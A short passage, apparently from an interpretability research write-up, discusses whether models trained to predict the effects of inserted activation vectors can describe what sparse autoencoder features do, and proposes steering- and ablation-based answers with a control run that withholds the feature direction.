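The inserted vectors were also ordinary activations, not autoencoder features, and the outputs were single words from a short list. Li and colleagues did train on autoencoder features in a separate task, but used labels describing the inputs that activate each feature, as *SAEVerbalizer* does. Their results therefore show that a model can learn to predict some effects of an intervention, but not yet that it can describe what a feature does.

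The format would suit features, however. One of the training questions is how the output would change if a given vector were added at certain tokens of a given text. If the vector is a decoder direction, the question is about steering, and the correct answer can differ from text to text, as it must for a copying feature. The researchers could get the correct answers from steering or ablation runs. They would still need to repeat the test without giving the describer the direction, because a describer that does almost as well without it is mostly predicting from the text.
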